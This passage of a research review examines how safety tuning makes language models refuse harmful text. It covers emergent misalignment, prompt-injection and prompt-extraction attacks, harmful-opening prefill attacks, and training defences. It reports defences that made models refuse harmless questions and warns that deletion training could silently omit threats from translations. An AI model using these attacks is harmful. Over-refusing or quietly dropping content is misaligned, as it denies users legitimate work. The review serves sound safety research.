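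This fits An, Kim and Kim's evidence that pretraining supplies much of what a model needs to refuse. It also means that a base model with almost no bias in its output may still be biased internally.

### Training on bad advice

Training a chat model on harmful answers in one narrow area can make it behave badly in many others, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Nguyen ran the coin-flip test on models that other researchers had trained to give bad medical advice, encourage dangerous sports or recommend risky investments. The user messages in that training were ordinary, harmless requests, and only the assistant's answers were bad.

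In Llama 3.1 8B, the sports and financial training changed the small positive bias to −0.14 and −0.17, so the model favored the outcome that led to the harmful task. The medical training brought the bias to about zero. In Qwen 2.5 14B, the sports and financial training cut it from +0.62 to about +0.11. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model changed least.

The bias fell by about 0.5 in Qwen 2.5 14B and by roughly 0.2 in Llama. The change in Llama looks the most dramatic because its bias started close to zero, so a smaller drop was enough to reverse it.

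Even a much smaller change to the weights, which could write to the activations in only one direction, removed about half of the bias in one set of Qwen models. The two sets of models differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't show how much the size of the change matters.

### Do stated preferences predict the bias?

If the bias comes from the assistant's own preferences, it should be largest for the harmful tasks that the assistant most strongly avoids. To check this, Nguyen showed six chat models the same pairs of tasks and asked which they would prefer to do, this time with the answer in the assistant's turn. The models preferred the harmless task in all 1,200 cases, so Nguyen measured the strength of each preference by comparing the probabilities of the two answers.

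For each harmful task, Nguyen separately averaged the strength of this preference and the coin-flip bias over the 10 harmless tasks paired with it. The two averages were positively correlated in every model, with $r$ between 0.49 and 0.86. After Nguyen put each model's figures on a common scale and pooled them, the correlation was 0.62, so differences in stated preference account for about 38% of the variation in the bias ($0.62^2$).

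The pooled result is weaker evidence than its $p$-value of below one in a million suggests, because its 60 points are the same 10 harmful tasks measured in six models and so are not independent. Within single models, only two of the six correlations were statistically significant. A third factor could also produce the correlation. If some tasks are more obviously terrible than others, a model might avoid them more strongly and also rate them as less likely to come up, without one causing the other.

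### Has the model just learned what users are like?

These results count against the idea that safety tuning creates a preference that applies only in the assistant's turn. Tuning shifts the model's prediction of what the user will say toward the assistant's own choices, even though no assistant header has appeared. This also requires the model to distinguish the harmful task from the harmless one while it is still reading the user's message.

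A less interesting explanation is that tuning indirectly taught the model what users tend to ask for. Nguyen argues that this would have the opposite effect, because safety data contains many harmful requests and should make a model expect more of them. That argument isn't conclusive, because only about 5% of the prompts in OLMo's supervised Instruct data came from safety datasets, so the model could equally have learned that users mostly want harmless things.

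The training stages provide a better answer. OLMo's bias did not rise during supervised training on more than two million prompts. The bad-advice experiments support the same conclusion, since the bias fell even though their users asked only for ordinary things.

Tuning could also make a model worse at predicting users in general. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found that the tuned version of one small Qwen model imitated real users less closely than the base version on a writing task. A general decline like this could explain why tuning changes predictions about users, but we would still need to explain why the change favors harmless tasks.

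### Predicting a coin flip is not refusing

None of this shows that refusal depends on a text's meaning. A model that predicts "tails" or "heads" has neither agreed to do the harmful task nor declined it. The harmful text is also labeled as the user's in every item, so the test can't show how a model treats the same text when it is labeled as the assistant's. A model could favor harmless outcomes in all its predictions and still refuse harmful text only when it attributes that text to the user.

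OLMo's safety scores are further evidence that the bias and refusal are separate, because the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model learned to behave safely on the developers' tests before the bias appeared. After supervised training, it scored 92.1 on those tests and had little or no coin-flip bias. After preference training, the bias had risen to +0.40 and the safety score had fallen to 88.9.

The bias may not be specific to safety either. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that models' preferences can influence forecasts in ordinary answers. When asked whether the AI bubble would pop, Claude models gave a lower probability if the user mentioned a possible investment in Anthropic than if the user mentioned one in OpenAI. In the coin-flip result, too, the model could be rating the outcome it prefers as more likely.

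Marks and colleagues describe a test that is closer to refusal. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a document that appeared to be instructions for making a biological weapon, with no chat format. The model always changed the subject immediately instead of adding to the instructions. The content hypothesis fits this result well. The speaker and position hypotheses don't explain it, because the text had no user, assistant or header. Continuation pressure would have led the model to continue the instructions.

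But this is only one example, and it involves an extreme kind of harm that developers may train against especially heavily. Marks and colleagues say that tuned models generally resist producing certain extremely harmful material outside the assistant's turn, but they give no rates. In Li and colleagues' tests, however, DeepSeek V3.2 often produced harmful content without the chat format. Researchers could test this directly by cutting off users' harmful requests partway, having the base and tuned versions of a model complete them, and measuring how often each adds harmful detail.

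### A wider persona or a changed predictor

Nguyen leaves open two explanations of the coin-flip bias. Both start from the view that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, or personas, and that later training develops one of them into the assistant.

The first explanation is that the assistant is still a character and the network underneath is still a neutral predictor, but the character's traits now affect how the model predicts other speakers. Marks and colleagues call this persona leakage. The second is that training has changed the predictor itself, so the preference for harmless tasks no longer belongs to any one character and can affect any text the model predicts.

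The simplest version of persona leakage doesn't easily explain predictions about coin flips. Even if the model predicts a user who dislikes harm as much as the assistant does, that user's character has no effect on how a fair coin lands, so the user would have to misreport the result. Marks and colleagues suggest another possibility that avoids this problem. The model may have learned to predict stories in which events turn out as the assistant would prefer.

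Other behavior suggests that any change to the predictor is limited. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without using the chat format, it continued the text as if the request were part of a computer file, much as a pretrained model might, instead of writing a poem.

Nguyen proposes training models to play distinct characters and checking whether the bias follows the character. That would help, but the training would also change the predictor. Asking one model to play a villain in its own turns would not change its weights, so a change in its predictions for the user would be better evidence that the bias comes from the character. Nguyen also suggests rewriting the test so that the coin flip and the tasks involve only third parties. If the bias remained when two strangers flipped a coin over jobs not meant for an AI, it would be hard to attribute to the assistant's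 part in the conversation.

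## Can balanced training data make refusal follow meaning?

If a gap in the safety data makes refusal depend on the speaker or the position, filling the gap should reduce that dependence. Data balancing does this by adding training examples until speaker or position no longer predicts whether to refuse. In the toy calculation, it removed the speaker's influence completely.

Balancing the training data also tests the explanation for the original problem, provided that researchers evaluate the model on cases other than those they added. A model trained to refuse after 20 harmful tokens will get better at doing so, whatever caused the problem. Improvement on cases that weren't added is better evidence that the model has learned a general rule.

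As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have trained a model on the same harmful texts spread evenly across user and assistant turns and measured the effect on refusal. Researchers have balanced ordinary instructions across roles and, in separate work, harmful text across positions.

### Swapping the system's text with the user's

Wang and colleagues did the most thorough work on balancing training data by role. They studied whose instructions a model follows, but did not include harmful content.

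In the usual training against planted instructions, the suspicious instructions always come from the user, so a model can succeed by spotting suspicious wording and ignoring roles. To check for this, the researchers wrote system messages that told GPT-3.5 to decline certain requests, such as those for specific investment advice. They then added a sentence that canceled the restriction, either in the user's turn or in the system's.

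Whoever writes the system message is entitled to lift its restrictions, so a model that tracks roles should refuse less often when the system message cancels them than when the user does. The original GPT-3.5 refused 100% of the time when the cancelling sentence was in the user's turn and 74% when it was in the system message. A version tuned to resist planted instructions refused 99.8% and 99.2% of the time in the same two cases, so the tuning had made it less sensitive to roles. But a system message that sets a rule and then cancels it contradicts itself, so refusing may be a sensible response.

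For their main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 examples in which the user's text could be mistaken for a request. In one, the system instructions are to classify the answer to a question as a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user's text is "What if humans could live forever?" The correct output is "Hypothetical", because the user's text is only data. The researchers then tested the model on a different task, checking for a password, where the user's text was meant to extract the system instructions or hijack the decision. The model resisted 33% of each type of attack from the online game TensorTrust, up from 4% of each before training.

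The role swap showed why it did no better. The model had learned which kinds of task usually count as instructions. For example, grammar checking resembled the system's tasks in training, so the model obeyed requests for it even when they came from the user. This is the reverse of the speaker hypothesis, because the model used content to infer role.

The researchers added examples with the system and user text swapped, so that the kind of task no longer predicted the role. Resistance rose to 96% for extraction and 72% for hijacking. The training data contained neither the password job nor the attacks, so the benefit extended well beyond the added examples. Longer training can't explain the improvement, because at the batch size of 2 that the researchers give, the run with swapped examples stopped after about 1,000 examples, fewer than the original run.

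### A second shortcut and a gap in the numbering

The retrained model had a different weakness. It often followed the user when a few general sentences, such as one telling the model that it was an AI assistant, came before the system's key instruction. The same sentences had much less effect after the key instruction. In a simplified version with yes-or-no answers, inserting text before the key instruction cut accuracy from 100% to below 50%.

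To test whether the words mattered, the researchers replaced them with blank filler. They also tried changing only the position numbers, which tell a model where each token is in the sequence. Both changes had a similar effect, so the model was relying on closeness to the start of the text. It could still do so after the contents were swapped, because the system's turn still came first in every example.

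Adding examples with extra text before the instruction reduced this problem too. But Wang and colleagues argue that fixing shortcuts one at a time has no natural end, because the template's markers are a weak signal and a model will keep finding easier ones. They therefore made the roles easier to tell apart by adding a gap $d$ to the user's position numbers:

$$\text{position} = \begin{cases} j & \text{for the system's tokens} \\ j + d & \text{for the user's tokens} \end{cases}$$

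If the system's last token is number 8, the user's first token would normally be number 9. With a gap of 512, it becomes number 521. The order within each turn stays the same.

| Test on Llama-3-8B | Before training | Original examples | Original examples with gap | Swapped examples added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorTrust extraction | 4% | 33% | 62% | 96% |
| TensorTrust hijacking | 4% | 33% | 37% | 72% |
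| Gandalf Summarization | 10% | 90% | 85% | 94% |
| Gandalf Ignore | 0% | 86% | 94% | 94% |

The figures are shares of attempts that the model resisted. Gandalf is another online game. The gap helped models resist extraction but hardly helped against hijacking, and training on swapped examples worked at least as well on every test. The gap was more useful when combined with swapped examples, because it made Llama and Gemma models trained on them more resistant to text inserted before the key instruction. It only slightly reduced accuracy on ordinary password checks, which was 96% to 97% with the gap and 98% without it.

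The method covers only the boundary between a system turn and a user turn, while a real chat has many boundaries. It also serves a different goal from making refusal follow meaning, since a model that perceives roles more clearly could become more consistent at refusing only the user.

### Defenses that treat the end of a prompt as an attack

Unbalanced data can also give a model a new shortcut. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) put two unrelated, harmless exam questions in one prompt and gave it to models trained to resist planted instructions. One version of this training raised Llama 3's refusal rate on the second question from 4% to 90%. The trained model refused only 6% of the questions that came first.

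The researchers attribute this to training data in which attacks often come late in the prompt, so a late position predicts an attack. Certain words also predicted attacks. Adding a word that is common in attacks raised false refusals by as much as 50%, while adding an unrelated technical word did not raise them. The study used existing defenses and didn't retrain them on attacks spread throughout the prompt, so the cause is an inference. But the study shows how badly relying on position can affect people who ask harmless questions.

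### Training on recovery from a harmful opening

Qi and colleagues balanced the position of refusals in the training data with what they call safety recovery examples. Each contains a harmful request, the first part of a harmful answer, and then a refusal. The refusal begins abruptly, often in the middle of a step, and no human writer would write this way.

Their reasoning starts from the probability of a harmful answer, which is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest given that opening. Suppose a model begins a harmful answer only 0.1% of the time but always finishes the ones it begins. It looks safe because only one reply in a thousand is harmful. But if a prefill supplies the opening, the model gives the harmful answer every time. If training cuts the chance of finishing to 5%, the prefill works only 5% of the time.

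They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further with the loss

$$L = -\alpha \, \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] - (1-\alpha) \, \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

Here $x$ is a harmful request, $h_{\le k}$ is the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer, and $r$ is the refusal. The second term uses harmless requests $x'$ with the original model's answers $y'$ to preserve the model's ordinary behavior. The weight $\alpha$ was 0.2. In half the cases $k$ was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal, and in the rest it ranged from 1 to 100. The harmful tokens don't count toward the loss, so the model doesn't learn to write them.

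With only 256 harmful requests, the effect was large.

| Length of supplied harmful opening | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |

All of these lengths fall within the range used in training, so attacks that the training didn't include provide better evidence. The success rate of automatically optimized text added to the prompt fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on AdvBench. The success rate of attacks that only vary how randomly the model picks its words fell from 84.3% to 1.0% on one test set and from 54.9% to 11.3% on another. These attacks also work by getting the model past its usual refusal opening, so the result supports the idea that a lack of training at later positions was a common cause. General helpfulness fell slightly, with the model's win rate against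 an older OpenAI model dropping from 51.8% to 49.5%.

But recovery examples don't separate the speaker from the content, because the user's request is harmful in every one of them. Without examples where only the assistant's text is harmful, a model could learn to recheck the user's request at each point in the reply and never evaluate its own words.

### Openings longer than the training covered

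Zhang and colleagues later tested how far this kind of training generalizes. They supplied 500 tokens of a harmful answer to a Gemma 2 9B model trained to refuse partway through a reply. It refused in 58.1% of AdvBench cases, compared with 0.4% for the model without this training. On the other three test sets, the trained model refused in 47.0% to 61.3% of cases.

If the training used Qi and colleagues' range of up to 100 tokens, the model refused more than half the time at 500 tokens, five times the greatest depth in its training. That is more often than memorizing the added cases would produce, but much less often than a rule based on content would, since the text is at least as harmful after 500 tokens as after 50.

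Two further results suggest the new behavior was shallow in another sense. Fifty steps of further training on harmless instructions cut the model's refusal rate after 100 harmful tokens from 90% to 10%. One method of rewording requests also succeeded 94% of the time against the treated model, compared with 92% against the untreated model.

### A chance to refuse at every token

A recovery example has only one point at which the reply turns from harm to refusal. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* adds many more. Its method, decoupled refusal training, has a loss with two parts:

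$$L = -\log p_\theta(r \mid q, \hat r_{<k}) - \sum_{t=1}^{|\hat r|} \log p_\theta(\text{sorry} \mid q, \hat r_{<t})$$

The first part is much like Qi and colleagues' recovery examples, with a harmful request $q$, a harmful answer $\hat r$ cut off at a random point, and a safe reply $r$. The second part trains the model to give "sorry" as the next word at every position in the harmful answer, so a 300-token answer trains the model to refuse at 300 positions.

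The researchers trained open models on 60,000 ordinary examples and 3,000 harmful requests. On Llama-3-70B, six kinds of attack succeeded 70.6% of the time on average after standard safety tuning and 8.8% after training with their method. The model's average score on tests of mathematics, knowledge and general helpfulness was nearly the same, at 81.9 and 81.4 respectively. They also trained separate models with each part of the loss to measure what each part contributed.

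| Training of Llama-3-70B | Attack success, requests as code | Attack success, self-completion without a chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Standard refusals | 86.0% | 95.0% |
| With harmful openings | 88.0% | 25.0% |
| With "sorry" at every position | 28.0% | 5.0% |
| With both | 21.5% | 4.0% |

The self-completion test bears most directly on the diagnosis because it has no user label, assistant label or header, and the model just continues a text. Training on harmful openings still cut attack success by 70 percentage points, so what the model learned didn't depend on the chat format. When harm appeared only late in a programming task, training on harmful openings alone didn't help, and the model needed practice at every position. Direct preference optimization on the same pairs of safe and harmful replies didn't help with that task either, so seeing harmful text in training was apparently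 not enough without practice at turning away from it.

The method also raised the rate at which the model refused harmless questions that sound dangerous, from 18.8% to 64.0%. A model that had learned what makes a text harmful should not have started refusing so many more of them, so it probably learned in part to say "sorry" after alarming words.

Adding 200 borderline examples reduced false refusals to 18.0%, while average attack success rose from 8.8% to 13.2%. The 200 examples came from the same collection as the test questions, so the model may have improved less on other kinds of alarming-sounding questions.

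### Correcting the opening in both directions

If every supplied opening is harmful and every correct ending is a refusal, a model can do well by becoming more cautious in general. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They supplied the start of the reasoning and made it lean the wrong way, toward complying with harmful requests and toward refusing harmless ones. The model then had to finish the reasoning and answer, and reinforcement learning rewarded only a good final answer.

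They supplied such openings for half of the safety-related prompts and trained another copy on the same prompts without the openings. The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek's R1.

| Measure | Before training | Trained without openings | Trained with openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies to harmful requests | 57.8% | 96.8% | 99.7% |
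| The same, with unsafe reasoning supplied | 45.1% | 79.2% | 98.7% |
| Safe replies to disguised harmful requests | 24.4% | 72.9% | 88.8% |
| Helpfulness on harmless but alarming requests | 90.4 | 78.0 | 91.9 |

The third row is the best sign of general learning because those tests supplied no reasoning. The last row shows that the usual trade-off between safety and refusing harmless requests can be avoided. Training without openings made the model safer but more likely to refuse harmless requests, and training with them avoided that problem. A larger Qwen model didn't have the problem with either kind of training, scoring 96.8 on the same set of harmless requests both times.

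Unsafe openings always came with harmful requests, and overcautious openings always came with harmless ones, so a model could succeed on those prompts simply by doing the opposite of what the opening suggested. The prompts without openings should discourage this, because there the model has to rely on its own reasoning. In a related experiment that supplied openings only for harmful requests, the model became less safe when all of those requests had openings than when some did not. Peng and colleagues conclude that it had not learned to begin safe reasoning by itself. To test directly whether a model is just opposing the opening, researchers could supply cautious reasoning before a harmful request and see whether the model still refuses.

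Grading only the answer leaves another gap, since a model could put harmful details in its reasoning and then refuse. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the same kinds of openings on half its data but also grades the reasoning.

### Deleting harmful text and carrying on

A model can also recover without refusing. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) trained models to delete part of a reply. When the model detects that it has written something harmful, it produces a signal that gives the type of harm and the number of tokens to delete. The software removes those tokens from what the user sees, and the model continues from there.

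To teach the signal, the researchers took good answers to ordinary chat questions and inserted a harmful passage into each. They then used reinforcement learning, with another model judging each reply.

| What the model did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrote a safe reply with no deletion | +1 |
| Deleted harmful text and continued well | +1 |
| Deleted harmful text but continued badly | −0.2 |
| Deleted harmless text | −0.5 |
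| Left harmful text in place | −1 |

These rewards determine how cautious the model should be. Suppose it thinks a passage is harmful with probability $p$ and expects to continue well. Deleting the passage earns $p - 0.5(1-p)$ on average, and leaving it earns $(1-p) - p$. Deleting is better when $p$ is above 3/7, or about 43%, so the rewards slightly favor deletion.

Training with deletion cut Llama 3 8B's attack success rate on harmful requests from 27% to 1%, while reinforcement learning without deletion only brought it down to 25%. When the researchers inserted harmful material partway through, the rate fell from 81% to 3%. In a separate test, blocking the deletion signal in a fully trained model raised attack success from 1% to 18%, not far below the 24% for the model with no such training. The trained model therefore still began to write harmful text fairly often, and most of its safety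 came from deleting that text.

This is good evidence that a model can learn to act on harm in its own words, as the work on tying harm recognition to refusal also suggests. The inserted passages are closer than recovery examples to the missing case of harmful assistant text after a harmless request. But Sel and colleagues don't report separate results for harmless requests or compare the same passage under the user's label, so the experiment can't show whether the training made the model less sensitive to the speaker.

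Scores on four general tests stayed within half a point of the original model's, but those tests don't measure how often the model deletes harmless text. The researchers' judge was about 98% accurate on 100 handmade examples, but all 100 seem to contain a violation, so that figure doesn't measure how often the judge raises false alarms.

### Harmful text under both labels

A few developers have added training data that comes close to balancing who wrote the harmful text. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes safety training on conversations whose earlier turns contain harmful content. Only the last turn counts in training, and there the model learns to recover and refuse further harmful requests. But the final request is harmful too, so the model can succeed by judging only what the user wrote. The report also doesn't compare Beam with a version trained without these conversations.

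*Safety Pretraining* (2025) turns harmful web pages into dialogues in which one party makes a harmful request and the other declines and explains why. It then replaces the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or occupations, such as student and teacher, so a model trained on these dialogues can't tie refusal to the word "User". But the party that refuses is never the one that wrote the harmful request, so the model could learn to refuse other people's harmful text and still continue its own.

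A direct experiment would train two copies of a model on the same harmful passages and refusals. The unbalanced training set would put every passage in the user's turn, while the balanced set would put half of them in an earlier assistant turn, between a harmless request and a bland message asking the model to continue. Both sets would vary how early the passage appears, because Wang and colleagues' model began relying on position once content stopped working as a shortcut.

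The deciding test would put new passages under the tool label, which did not appear in either copy's safety training. If the empty cell is the cause, the balanced copy should refuse to extend those passages more often than the other copy. If it refused more often only under the assistant's label, it would have learned just one more special case.

### The wording of refusals

Researchers can also balance the replies. Kim and Kim, who linked false refusals to stock refusals in the training replies, also moved the refusal sentence within the reply, varied its wording, and replaced it with a phrase that doesn't refuse. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on one set of harmful requests and one set of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

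| Training reply to a harmful request | Harmful requests answered | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reason | 2% | 39% |
| Refusal in the middle of the reason | 3% | 58% |
| Refusal after the reason | 2% | 60% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 2% | 44% |
| One of 15 different refusals, then reason | 2% | 55% |
| Reason only | 2% | 71% |
| Reason only, naming the requested act | 4% | 80% |

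The polite phrase contains no refusal, but it did nearly as much damage as the stock refusal. Adding the same words only to replies to harmful requests seems to have been enough to tie those replies to surface features of the requests. Reasons that name the requested act worked best, perhaps because the model has to use the meaning of the request to produce them.

Kim and Kim also trained five models, each with the stock refusal added only to replies about one keyword, such as "shoot" or "money". Each model then answered fewer harmless questions containing its own keyword. For "shoot", the share answered fell from 88% to 72%, while the other four models answered 88% or 90% of the same questions. For "money", it fell from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% in the models trained on other keywords, so most of that drop had another cause. With 50 questions per keyword, differences of a few points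 are unreliable.

These results may explain some of the false refusals caused by decoupled refusal training, which trains a model to produce the same word at every position in thousands of harmful answers. A version that taught the model to follow harmful text with a specific reason for refusing might cause fewer. Putting the refusal later in the answer doesn't have to cause false refusals, since Kim and Kim's models did better with the refusal in the middle or at the end.

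### Translating, quoting and classifying

Recovery training could also make a model worse at legitimate work with harmful text. A model that translates a threatening letter has to write threats in its own turn, and recovery examples teach it to stop in that situation. Filling the empty cell only with refusals would push the model toward the strict content rule, which forbids such work.

The experiments on recovery examples, decoupled refusal training and backtracking don't measure whether models refuse legitimate tasks that involve harmful text. They test mathematics, general knowledge, programming or chat, and some include harmless questions that sound dangerous. A model could pass all these tests and still refuse to classify an abusive post. Better data would include both harmful text that the model should handle and harmful text that it should refuse to extend.

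| Task | Harmful text in the user's turn | Harmful text in the assistant's turn |
|---|---|---|
| Classify it, quote it or translate it for a moderator | Do the task | Do the task |
| Add detail or fill in missing parts | Refuse | Refuse |

In balanced training data, the task predicts whether the model should refuse, regardless of the speaker. The proportion of harmful passages the model should refuse must be the same for both speakers, but the number of passages can differ. For example, if the model should refuse 900 of 1,000 harmful passages in the user's turn and 90 of 100 in the assistant's, the speaker label doesn't help predict refusal. Developers would still have to decide whether the model should refuse in disputed cases, such as translating weapon instructions.

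Deletion also carries the risk that nobody will notice it, whereas a refused translation is at least obvious to the person who asked for it. A model trained to remove harmful passages and carry on could leave the worst threat out of a letter, and a court would have no way of knowing that the original was more serious.
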